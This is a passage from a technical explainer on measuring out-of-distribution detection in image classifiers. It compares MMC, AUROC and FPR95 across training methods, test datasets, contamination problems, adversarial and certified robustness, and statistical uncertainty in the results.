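Hein and colleagues provide a larger set of comparisons. They trained the same network in three ways:

- Plain training uses only the labelled images.
- Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises confidence on them.
- Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first alters each noise image to make the network more confident, then penalises confidence on the altered image.

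Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half have random pixels. Hein and colleagues blur both kinds and then restore the contrast. The penalty for a noise image is ln c, where c is the confidence. With K classes, the penalty is 0 for a certain prediction and −ln K for a uniform one, so minimising it pushes the confidence down towards 1/K. ACET can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it searches in 40 steps for the change that raises the confidence most. It needs this search because CEDA networks can still be very confident about images close to the noise.

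The table gives the results for photographs and house numbers, with AUROC computed from confidence. The LSUN images show classrooms, and the ImageNet images exclude classes similar to those in CIFAR-10.

| Trained on | Tested on | MMC: plain | MMC: CEDA | MMC: ACET | AUROC: plain | AUROC: CEDA | AUROC: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN (ID) | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.978 | – | – | – |
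| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.414 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 | 0.945 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.368 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (ID) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
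| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 (ID) | 0.751 | 0.734 | 0.728 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.290 | 0.234 | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.530 | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
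| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 0.531 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.744 | 0.749 | 0.752 |

The measures agree wherever MMC-out falls sharply. For example, on house numbers, ACET cut the CIFAR-10 network's MMC-out by two thirds with almost no change in MMC-in, and the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981.

When the two averages are this far apart, AUROC can't be very low. For any confidence t between 1/K and 1, at least (MMC-in − t)/(1 − t) of the ID inputs have a confidence above t. At most (MMC-out − 1/K)/(t − 1/K) of the OOD inputs do. An ID input above t always ranks correctly against an OOD input at or below t, so whenever both factors are positive:

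AUROC ≥ (MMC-in − t)/(1 − t) × [1 − (MMC-out − 1/K)/(t − 1/K)]

For the ACET network on house numbers, choosing t = 0.7 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.60. For the plain network, the best choice of t guarantees only 0.06. Both networks' actual AUROCs were much higher than these minimums, but we could infer almost nothing about the plain network's AUROC from its two averages alone.

### When confidence falls on familiar data too

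CEDA lowered MMC-out in all twelve comparisons, but AUROC fell in five of them. When the CIFAR-100 network was tested on CIFAR-10, for example, CEDA improved MMC-out from 0.560 to 0.547 but worsened AUROC from 0.718 to 0.711. MMC-in fell even more, from 0.751 to 0.734. The network became slightly less confident about familiar and unfamiliar photographs alike, so its lower MMC-out did not mean that it detected unfamiliar ones better. The same thing happened with the LSUN classrooms.

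These differences are small. With 10,000 images in each test set, an AUROC of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.004, and retraining a network can change the result by more than that. In *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on training calibrated networks, one method's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.008 over three runs. The table therefore doesn't prove that CEDA makes detection worse in general, but for these networks, MMC-out and AUROC lead to opposite choices.

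The strength of a Bayesian network's prior can cause a larger shift. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Huix and colleagues, strengthening the prior at first raised entropies more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, but strengthening it further made predictions uncertain on both.

### When the averages hide the shape

A fall in confidence on familiar data can't explain every disagreement. On the ImageNet photographs, CEDA lowered the CIFAR-10 network's MMC-out by 0.008 and its MMC-in by 0.003. The gap between the averages widened, yet AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.853.

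An example with two digits and two letters shows how this can happen:

| | Digits | Letters | MMC-in − MMC-out | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| After | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

The second letter's confidence falls by 0.20, which lowers the average a lot, but it was already below that of both digits. One digit's confidence falls by only 0.02, which hardly changes the average but puts it below that of the first letter. MMC-out alone can miss even larger differences, as with the digit classifiers that both had an MMC-out of 0.55 but had AUROCs of 1 and 0.5.

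The shape of the confidence distributions also explains why MMC-out and AUROC disagree between tasks. The plain CIFAR-100 network had the better (lower) MMC-out, 0.570 on house numbers compared with 0.821 for the plain MNIST network on handwritten letters. But the MNIST network had the better AUROC, 0.883 compared with 0.710. The gap between MMC-in and MMC-out was about the same for both, 0.181 for CIFAR-100 and 0.170 for MNIST, so it doesn't account for the difference in AUROC.

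The MNIST network's MMC-in was 0.991, so at least 91% of the digits had a confidence above 0.9. A letter with a confidence of 0.9 would rank below nearly all the digits, as it should, even though 0.9 is far too high for a letter. CIFAR-100 is a harder task, and the network misclassified 32% of its test images. The network's MMC-in was 0.751, so at least a sixth of the familiar photographs had a confidence of 0.9 or less. Confidence varied so much on the familiar photographs that many of them ranked below house numbers.

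### Calibration and ranking

An underconfident classifier can still rank inputs well, as the Bayesian network in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* showed. The paper uses entropy as the score for AUROC. Its method starts with an ordinary trained network, uses the Laplace approximation to put a normal distribution around the trained weights, and makes predictions with weights drawn from that distribution.

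When this distribution is too wide, some draws produce very bad predictions, and including them in the average makes the network underconfident. One remedy is to narrow the distribution. The paper instead proposes keeping it wide and replacing the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. The paper also tests a Gaussian process version of the linear model, computed from 3,200 training images. The OOD data were MNIST digits for the Fashion-MNIST networks and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks.

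| Prediction method | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.39% | 0.017 | 0.864 | 80.92% | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Bayesian, wide distribution | 84.42% | 0.411 | 0.945 | 21.74% | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Bayesian, narrowed distribution | 91.20% | 0.024 | 0.947 | 80.78% | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linear approximation | 92.25% | 0.012 | 0.955 | 81.37% | 0.084 | 0.843 |
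| Gaussian process | 91.36% | 0.007 | 0.918 | 81.01% | 0.017 | 0.820 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the wide distribution had terrible calibration but a much better AUROC than the ordinary network. Its MMC-in was only about 0.43, assuming it was underconfident in every bin. The ordinary network's was at least 0.89. Someone could still use the wide distribution to flag unfamiliar images, with a threshold set on familiar ones, but not to estimate how likely a label was to be right.

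Underconfidence doesn't guarantee a good ranking, though. On CIFAR-10, the wide distribution had the worst AUROC, and the network classified only 22% of the images correctly. Its ECE was still fairly low because its confidence was low too. When Huix and colleagues made the prior too strong, accuracy and confidence both collapsed, so ECE was again low.

The Gaussian process had the best calibration on both datasets, and the linear approximation had the best AUROC. The paper also compares the narrowed distribution with and without the linear approximation, for two kinds of network on each of three datasets. In all six comparisons, the better-calibrated option had the lower AUROC, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

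Newer comparisons also find that the best-calibrated method isn't always the best detector. *VOLTA* reports an AUROC of 0.802 for its own method on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.842 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.861 for a method called Hyperbolic. Those two are clearly better for detection alone, but they were considerably worse calibrated, each with an ECE above 0.04. The paper describes its own method as striking an excellent balance. Adjusting the temperature of the other two might improve their calibration without changing the ranking much.

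*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) tested training that directly rewards calibration on familiar data. This improved calibration but did not raise the probability of detecting an OOD input. Bayesian networks detected more OOD inputs than ordinary networks did, but their confidences on OOD data were spread almost evenly over the whole range. Training the networks to have low confidence on OOD inputs greatly improved detection, with or without the reward for calibration.

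Calibration and AUROC can also improve together. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) used ImageNet to test three methods that give each raw output an average and a variance instead of a single value. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with an S-shaped function (the sigmoid or the cumulative normal distribution), and changing the training loss to match, improved both ECE and AUROC for all three methods. Because the change affected training, it could alter what the networks learned, which adjusting the temperature afterwards can't do.

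Their AUROCs were still only about 0.63 to 0.64 on the mildest version of the test, where the unfamiliar images were ImageNet photographs with slight blur, noise or other damage. These photographs belong to the trained classes, so a good classifier can often classify them correctly with high confidence.

### Entropy in one measure, confidence in another

Papers often plot entropy but report MMC, which uses confidence, and the two can disagree about which classifier is better. For every letter, one classifier might give two digits a probability of 0.5 each, while another gives one digit 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits. The first classifier is better by MMC-out because its confidence is lower, but the second is better by the entropy curve because its entropy is higher.

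AUROC can also depend on whether the score is entropy or confidence. If a blurred digit gets the even split and a letter gets the 0.6 prediction, the pair is ordered correctly by entropy but not by confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the two scores gave highly correlated results, which suggests that the choice rarely matters much, but it can determine which of two close classifiers has the higher AUROC.

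Mucsányi and colleagues provide a real example with two kinds of entropy: predictive entropy and its aleatoric part, which they call expected entropy. They computed expected entropy from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The two methods in the table are HET, which learns the variances of the raw outputs during training, and a Laplace approximation for the last layer only. Both methods use the cumulative normal distribution.

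| Score | HET: AUROC | Laplace: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.6277 | 0.6296 |
| Expected entropy | 0.6353 | 0.6321 |

Laplace is ahead when the score is predictive entropy, and HET is ahead when it is expected entropy. The first difference is within the variation between training runs, and the second only slightly exceeds that variation. Researchers should therefore use the same score for every classifier and choose it before they see the results. If each classifier gets whichever score suits it best, part of a classifier's advantage may come from having more scores to choose from.

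### Reading the measures together

The table below lists common patterns and their likely meaning. "High" and "low" are relative to the number of classes and the difficulty of the task, and judging whether MMC-in is too high or too low also requires the classifier's accuracy. The curves are cumulative entropy plots, so a curve near the upper left means confident predictions.

| MMC-in | MMC-out | AUROC | Entropy curves | Likely meaning |
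|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, close to accuracy | Low | High | ID upper left, OOD lower right | The classifier separates the data well and is suitably unsure about unfamiliar inputs |
| High | High | High | Both upper left, with a gap at very low entropies | The ranking is good, but the probabilities on unfamiliar inputs are misleading; a threshold set on ID data can still work |
| Well below accuracy | Low | High | Both towards the lower right, OOD further | The classifier is underconfident but ranks well; a lower temperature may help |
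| Low | Low | Near 0.5 | Both lower right, almost the same | The classifier is unsure about everything and may have learned little |
| High | High | Near 0.5 | Both upper left, almost the same | The classifier treats unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones |
| High | Medium | High | OOD rises steeply in the middle | The classifier is moderately unsure about nearly all unfamiliar inputs |
| High | Medium | Medium or low | OOD rises near 0, stays flat, then rises near ln K | The classifier is certain about some unfamiliar inputs, and someone should look at them |
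| Lower than a rival's | Lower than a rival's | No better than the rival's | Both further right than the rival's | The classifier is more cautious in general but no better at detection |
| Lower than MMC-out | Higher than MMC-in | Below 0.5 | OOD mostly above ID | The classifier is more certain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones |

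## How much do the results depend on the test data?

AUROC and MMC-out depend on a pair of datasets as well as the classifier, and changing either dataset can change the result as much as changing the classifier. The ordinarily trained MNIST network of Hein and colleagues would look almost perfect if the only results reported were for grey photographs, where its AUROC was 0.996, but its AUROC was 0.972 against clothing and 0.883 against handwritten letters. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the digits, it accepted 0.3% of the photographs, 12.1% of the clothing and 37.4% of the letters.

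Swapping the training and unfamiliar datasets also changes the AUROC. Hein and colleagues' plain SVHN network had an AUROC of 0.935 against CIFAR-100, but their plain CIFAR-100 network had only 0.710 against SVHN.

The choice of OOD data can also reverse the order of two detectors. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors on several pairs of datasets. They included the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes, and NNGuide, which adjusts a classifier's confidence by the image's similarity to training images. Both used a CIFAR-100 classifier, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar photographs. The Mahalanobis detector caught 41% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and NNGuide caught 10%. On MNIST digits, the Mahalanobis detector caught 19% and NNGuide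 caught 33%. These are averages over 100 repetitions, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar data

A test is only valid if the OOD images really are unfamiliar. This is hard to ensure for ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the popular OOD datasets for ImageNet-1k and counted those that showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes:

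| OOD dataset | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k classes by definition. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet-1k has a "hay" class. Others contain a familiar object by chance, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

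A detector that accepts the zebra is right, but the test counts this as an error. Let p be the share of images with a familiar object, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and b the share of truly unfamiliar images that it accepts. The measured FPR95 is then:

measured FPR95 = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose half of the images in a test set of "unfamiliar" data contain a familiar object. A strong detector accepts 95% of the images with familiar objects and 10% of the others, so its measured FPR95 is 52.5%. A weak detector accepts 50% and 30% respectively, so its measured FPR95 is 40%. The weak detector gets the better (lower) score because it fails to recognise many of the familiar objects. On Places, even a perfect detector, which accepted 95% of the images with familiar objects and none of the others, would have a measured FPR95 of about 57%. Its AUROC would be about 0.70 if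 the familiar objects in Places got the same scores as those in the ImageNet test set.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found real cases of this. A vision transformer, a strong type of image classifier, confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, which counted as a mistake. An older and weaker network, ResNet-50, missed the pole, and its low confidence counted as correct. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with confidence as the score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis detector improved more on both datasets, so the contamination had hidden part of its advantage.

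The replacement dataset, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its creators inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of a familiar object or that they were unsure about. They also read the ImageNet labels broadly. For example, one class's label includes both "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean species, so they did not count photographs of Sumatran orangutans as unfamiliar.

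### Unfamiliar objects in the familiar data

The ImageNet validation set, which serves as the familiar data in these tests, has the opposite problem, in that some of its images may not show any of the 1,000 classes. The 2026 ReImageNet project checked the labels of all 50,000 images and could not assign 2,597 of them to a class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined these 2,597 images to find the ones that show something outside the 1,000 classes.

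Two annotators labelled each image independently. For each image, they had a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that another model ranked closest to the image, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. Each annotator judged the image to be unfamiliar, familiar or ambiguous, and had to name the object if it was unfamiliar. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three then agreed.

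They found 655 unfamiliar images, 962 that belonged to an ImageNet class, and 980 they could not decide on. The 655 images show 522 different things. One is a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which was labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray.

These 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, and rejecting any of them has counted as a false alarm. This hardly affects AUROC, since a detector that ranked every image perfectly by its true content would still score about 0.993 instead of 1. The effect on FPR95 can be larger, because its threshold rejects only 2,500 of the 50,000 images. About a quarter of a perfect detector's rejections would be images it was right to reject.

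Rozumnyi and colleagues then used the 655 images as an OOD dataset. The table shows the results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers they tested on the corrected labels. For each dataset and measure, it gives the best result of 21 detectors.

| OOD dataset | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
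| Species, full | 10,000 | 40.2% | 88.4% |
| Species, without familiar objects | 172 | 15.1% | 97.4% |
| IN1k-OOD, full | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| IN1k-OOD, without familiar objects | 235 | 35.7% | 91.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Species looks much harder than NINCO before the familiar objects are removed and slightly easier afterward. The new images are the hardest by FPR95, with none of the other seven classifiers scoring better than 64.4% on them.

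The new images are difficult partly because human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of an ImageNet class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or a similar species. The 65.0% therefore measures how well a detector performs on images that people also mistake for familiar ones, not on typical unfamiliar photographs.

The images contain enough information to do much better. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written names. One of these models, SigLIP2, had an FPR95 of 51.3% when given GPT-5.4's list of close relatives of each ImageNet class, and 6.0% when given the names of the 522 things actually in the images. Nobody would have the second list in practice, but the result suggests the main difficulty is knowing which alternatives to consider.

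### Images chosen to fool the classifier

AUROC averages over the images in the OOD dataset, so it can be almost perfect even if very similar images would fool the classifier. Hein and colleagues tested this by starting from blurred noise images and searching for small changes that made each network as confident as possible. The search had the same limit on pixel changes as in ACET training, but took 200 steps instead of 40.

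The plain MNIST network had an AUROC of 0.998 on the original noise but 0.031 on the altered noise, even though the altered images still looked nothing like digits. Its average confidence on the noise rose from 0.463 to 1.000. When a digit was paired with an altered image, the network was more confident in the altered image about 97% of the time.

| Trained on | Plain: noise | Plain: altered noise | CEDA: noise | CEDA: altered noise | ACET: altered noise |
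|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.943 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.672 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.998 |

CEDA, which trains a network to be unsure about noise, gave a perfect AUROC on noise for all four networks, but three of them failed almost completely when the noise was altered. ACET networks, which had seen altered noise in training, did well on both, but this protection was fairly specific to noise. When Hein and colleagues altered the CIFAR-100 test photographs to make the network misclassify them, the ACET network's AUROC for detecting these photographs was only 0.267.

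A search like this can prove that a classifier is weak but not that it is safe, because a better search might find worse images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore calculated a limit that no search can beat. The calculation uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take:

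1. Let each pixel of the OOD image vary by up to ε in either direction.
2. For each unit in the next layer, find the highest possible value by combining its positive weights with the highest inputs and its negative weights with the lowest inputs. Do the reverse for the lowest value. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value is between −0.1 and 0.9. After a ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.9.
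3. Repeat this up to the last layer, and find the most by which each raw output k could exceed each other output l. Call this d(k, l).
4. The confidence can't exceed the largest value, over the classes k, of 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−d(k, l))], where the sum runs over the other classes.
5. Compute the AUROC with these upper limits for the OOD images and the ordinary confidences for the ID images.

The result is a guaranteed AUROC that the true AUROC can't fall below, because no allowed change to the OOD images can raise their confidences above the limits. For example, with ten classes, if no output can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 0.23. The limits are often loose because the method treats the units in a layer as if they could all take their extreme values at once. A low guaranteed AUROC may therefore be due to loose limits rather than a weak network.

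Bitterwolf and colleagues made the limits useful by training networks to keep them low on a large collection of photographs. One of their CIFAR-10 networks was guaranteed to have confidence below 22.7% on a picture of a chimpanzee, even if each pixel changed by up to 0.01. Requiring a low limit for every training photograph also made the CIFAR-10 networks less confident on familiar images, since some of the photographs resembled CIFAR-10 classes. They therefore required a low limit only for the easier photographs, and low confidence without a guarantee for the rest.

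A later method, described in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), combines the classifier with a separate certified detector and gives guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection performance. The guarantees still cover only small changes to the image. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) notes that certified methods aren't competitive with adversarially trained ones when each pixel may change by 8/255, about three times the 0.01 in the chimpanzee example.

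### Cues that have nothing to do with unfamiliarity

Familiar and unfamiliar data can differ in some irrelevant way that a detector picks up. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, in this case to land a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault such as a stuck engine begins at step 166. A detector gives every step an anomaly score. A natural test is to treat the steps before the fault as familiar and those after it as anomalous, and to compute the AUROC.

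Mittag and colleagues also ran this test on flights with no fault, still labelling every step from 166 onwards as anomalous. The AUROC should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.812 (95% confidence interval 0.761 to 0.865) for the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar flight paths diverge. Five of the other seven detectors scored between 0.637 and 0.675. The detectors' scores drift during a normal flight, and a spacecraft behaves differently near the ground than at the start of its descent, so the detectors were partly distinguishing late steps from early ones.

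The solution is to match the timing. For each flight with a fault, Mittag and colleagues take a fault-free flight from the same random starting point and compare the scores at the same steps after the fault began. A score that merely rises with time rises in both flights, so it doesn't separate them. With matched timing, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC over nine kinds of fault fell from 0.901 to 0.539, little better than guessing. The AUROC of the best detector, which predicts each next state and measures the error, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. These numbers come from one simulated task with 20 flights per fault, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks, but the test on fault-free data takes little effort and is useful for any task.

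Image datasets can also contain cues to their source, such as the camera, image size or compression. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that most OOD datasets for ImageNet come from other sources, which a detector could exploit. Their own 655 images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so this cue is largely absent. A test for the cue would use images of familiar objects from the OOD dataset's source. If a detector flagged those as unfamiliar too, its AUROC would partly measure where the images came from.

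### Choices that favour a method

Researchers can also raise a score by tuning a detector on the OOD data they then use to evaluate it, as Liang and colleagues did when they chose ODIN's temperature. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured the effect of a related practice in detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules with an abnormal structure. These detectors train only on normal graphs, but some published code saves the network at many points during training and keeps the version with the best AUROC on the test set.

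Choosing each detector's version by its AUROC on the test graphs, instead of using the final version, raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points across 12 detectors and nine datasets (95% confidence interval 3.97 to 6.24). To find out why, Lu and Yan chose the version on one half of the test graphs and reported its AUROC on the other half. About half of the gain was linked to choosing and reporting on the same graphs. The top two detectors stayed the same whichever rule Lu and Yan used, but the order below them changed.

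The best of several noisy results will be too high on average, even when no version is really better. If ten versions of a network have the same true AUROC, and each measured value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The results in the EVA02-L table are optimistic in a similar way because they use the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, and a real user would also have to settle on one detector. With a single detector for every dataset, the gap in FPR95 between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the next hardest dataset shrinks from 16.8 points to 12.0.

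Using a separate threshold for each OOD dataset gives a detector another unrealistic advantage. The less common version of FPR95, which Mittag and colleagues use, does this automatically because its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. When the spacecraft's movements were exaggerated, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and an FPR95 of 17%. But its alarm threshold, set in advance on normal flights, was so high that the alarm came an average of 297 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334.

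Averaging over easy and hard datasets can hide failures. EVA02-L's average FPR95 over the 14 older and cleaned datasets was 21.2%, but its FPR95 on individual datasets ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%. In the NINCO experiments, Bitterwolf and colleagues found equally large differences between classes within one dataset. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector had the lowest average FPR95 of the combinations they tested. However, it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. They recommend a cumulative plot of the FPR95 over the classes. The area above its curve is the average FPR95, just as the area above a cumulative entropy curve is the mean entropy.

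Bitterwolf and colleagues also suggest simple tests that any detector should pass, such as rejecting plain black images, which a broken camera might produce. They count a detector as failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and they report the number of failures separately because failures can be hidden in a good average. Some otherwise strong detectors failed. With one ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while a threshold on ordinary confidence rejected them all.

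Ties are a smaller problem, but they can matter for very confident classifiers. Computers usually store confidences to about seven significant figures, so a confidence of 0.999999999 becomes exactly 1. If this happens to 30% of the digits and 10% of the letters, 3% of the digit–letter pairs are tied, and the AUROC can differ by up to 3 points depending on whether the program counts ties as correct or incorrect. Counting each tie as one half puts the AUROC in the middle. Bitterwolf and colleagues, in their work on certified detection, measure the AUROC conservatively when confidences are indistinguishable. If the raw outputs are available, it is better to rank by the total probability of all classes except the predicted one, because computers can store tiny numbers much more precisely than numbers close to 1.

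### Which differences would appear again?

Training starts from random weights, and many experiments also choose the unfamiliar classes at random, so repeating an experiment can change which method scores best. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports 1,000 trials per method, each with its own random choice of unfamiliar classes. The researchers then repeatedly drew five trials per method, the number a typical paper uses, and recorded which method had the best average. On Tiny ImageNet, with AUPR-Out as the measure, every method had more than a 15% chance of having the best average, including the simple threshold on confidence.

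Work on text has had the same weakness. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) criticises earlier studies for mostly relying on a single trained model. Its own experiments use three random seeds and several stages of training for each model.

Hundreds of repetitions take a lot of computation, so Urrea-Castaño and colleagues looked for a way to get stable comparisons with less. Their method is a form of cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and uses each part in turn for testing. They divide the familiar data so that every part has the same mix of classes. They divide the unfamiliar data by class, so that a detector trained on some unfamiliar examples is tested on different unfamiliar classes.

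To check the cross-validation method, they first repeated an ordinary random split 100 times and noted which of the 28 pairs of detectors differed significantly. They then ran the cross-validation ten times. With AUROC and a significance level of 0.05, the pairs that differed in the first test also differed in an average of 9.2 of the ten runs, while the other pairs appeared to differ in 0.9. With the share of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false alarm rate, the averages were 9.8 and 2.0.

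The second figure is less worrying than it looks, because most of the apparent differences came from borderline cases. Nine pairs did not differ in the reference on this measure, and together they produced 18 apparent differences. Fifteen came from two pairs whose p-values in the reference were 0.059 and 0.074, just above the limit. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues suggest that the cross-validation may have found real differences that the reference missed. More generally, with 28 comparisons at a level of 0.05, one or two will usually look significant even if all the detectors are equally good, unless the level is adjusted for the number of comparisons.

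### A confidence interval for AUROC

The uncertainty that comes from a limited number of test inputs is easy to estimate. For each ID input, find the share of OOD inputs with a higher uncertainty score. For each OOD input, find the share of ID inputs with a lower score. Both sets of shares have the AUROC as their average, and the standard error is:

standard error = √(variance of the ID shares / number of ID inputs + variance of the OOD shares / number of OOD inputs)

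In the example of four digits and four letters, the digits' shares are 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4, and the letters' shares are 1/4, 3/4, 1 and 1. The variances are 0.042 and 0.125, so the standard error is 0.20. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUROC of 0.75 would run from 0.35 to above 1, so eight inputs are far too few. With 10,000 inputs of each kind in the same pattern, the standard error would be about 0.0035 and the interval would run from 0.743 to 0.757.

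An alternative is the bootstrap, which draws new test sets at random from the original ones, with replacement, computes the AUROC each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This is more flexible when inputs come in groups. For example, the steps of one flight are not independent, so Mittag and colleagues drew whole flights rather than single steps. To compare two detectors, one should draw the same inputs for both and find the interval for the difference between their AUROCs, because images that are hard for one detector are often hard for the other.

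The same reasoning applies to FPR95. If the threshold is fixed, FPR95 is a proportion, and its standard error with n OOD inputs is at most 1/(2√n). For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, that limit is 1.95 percentage points. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked whether the dataset's small size could explain their result by drawing 1,000 random sets of 655 images from each of the 14 other datasets. The average FPR95 across these sets was always within 0.13 points of the value for the full dataset, so a small dataset makes the result less precise but not systematically higher or lower.

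These intervals cover only the choice of test inputs, not the variation between training runs, which must be measured by retraining the network, or the variation between OOD datasets, which can be much larger. In the experiment with 655 images, the standard deviation of the FPR95 was less than 2 points across random choices of images and 12.7 to 16.4 points across datasets, depending on the classifier.

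## Do these measures show that a classifier knows what it does not know?

Even on a clean test set, a precise AUROC only describes how well one score separates two sets of inputs. Readers often take it as evidence of three abilities at once: recognising inputs from another distribution, being unsure of a label when the evidence is weak, and being unsure of the labels that are wrong. But an input can call for one of these without the others. Suppose a network has learned handwritten digits:

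| Input | From another distribution? | Reason to be unsure which digit it is? | Is the network's label wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 | No | Yes | About half the time |
| A 1 that looks exactly like a 7 | No | No | Yes |
| A clearly printed 7 | Yes | No | No |
| The letter I | Yes | No | Yes |
| The letter K | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three answers agree only for the K. Tests that use letters as unfamiliar data consist mostly of inputs like the K, so we can't tell from a high AUROC which ability produced it.

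### Label uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence and entropy are the wrong scores for detecting OOD data. They measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is right, rather than whether the input came from the training distribution. Label uncertainty is misleading when a familiar input is ambiguous or an unfamiliar input looks like a clear case of a known class.

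ImageNet contains many familiar but ambiguous images. One photograph may show a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, each with its own class. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the test images that deserve several labels. Networks ranging from the small ResNet-18 to a very large vision transformer were much less certain about these images than about the rest. The AUROC for distinguishing these ambiguous images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000, was only about 0.6. Dividing the probability between "desk" and "monitor" is sensible when a photograph shows both. Making a network more certain about such images might raise the AUROC, but it would make the predictions worse.

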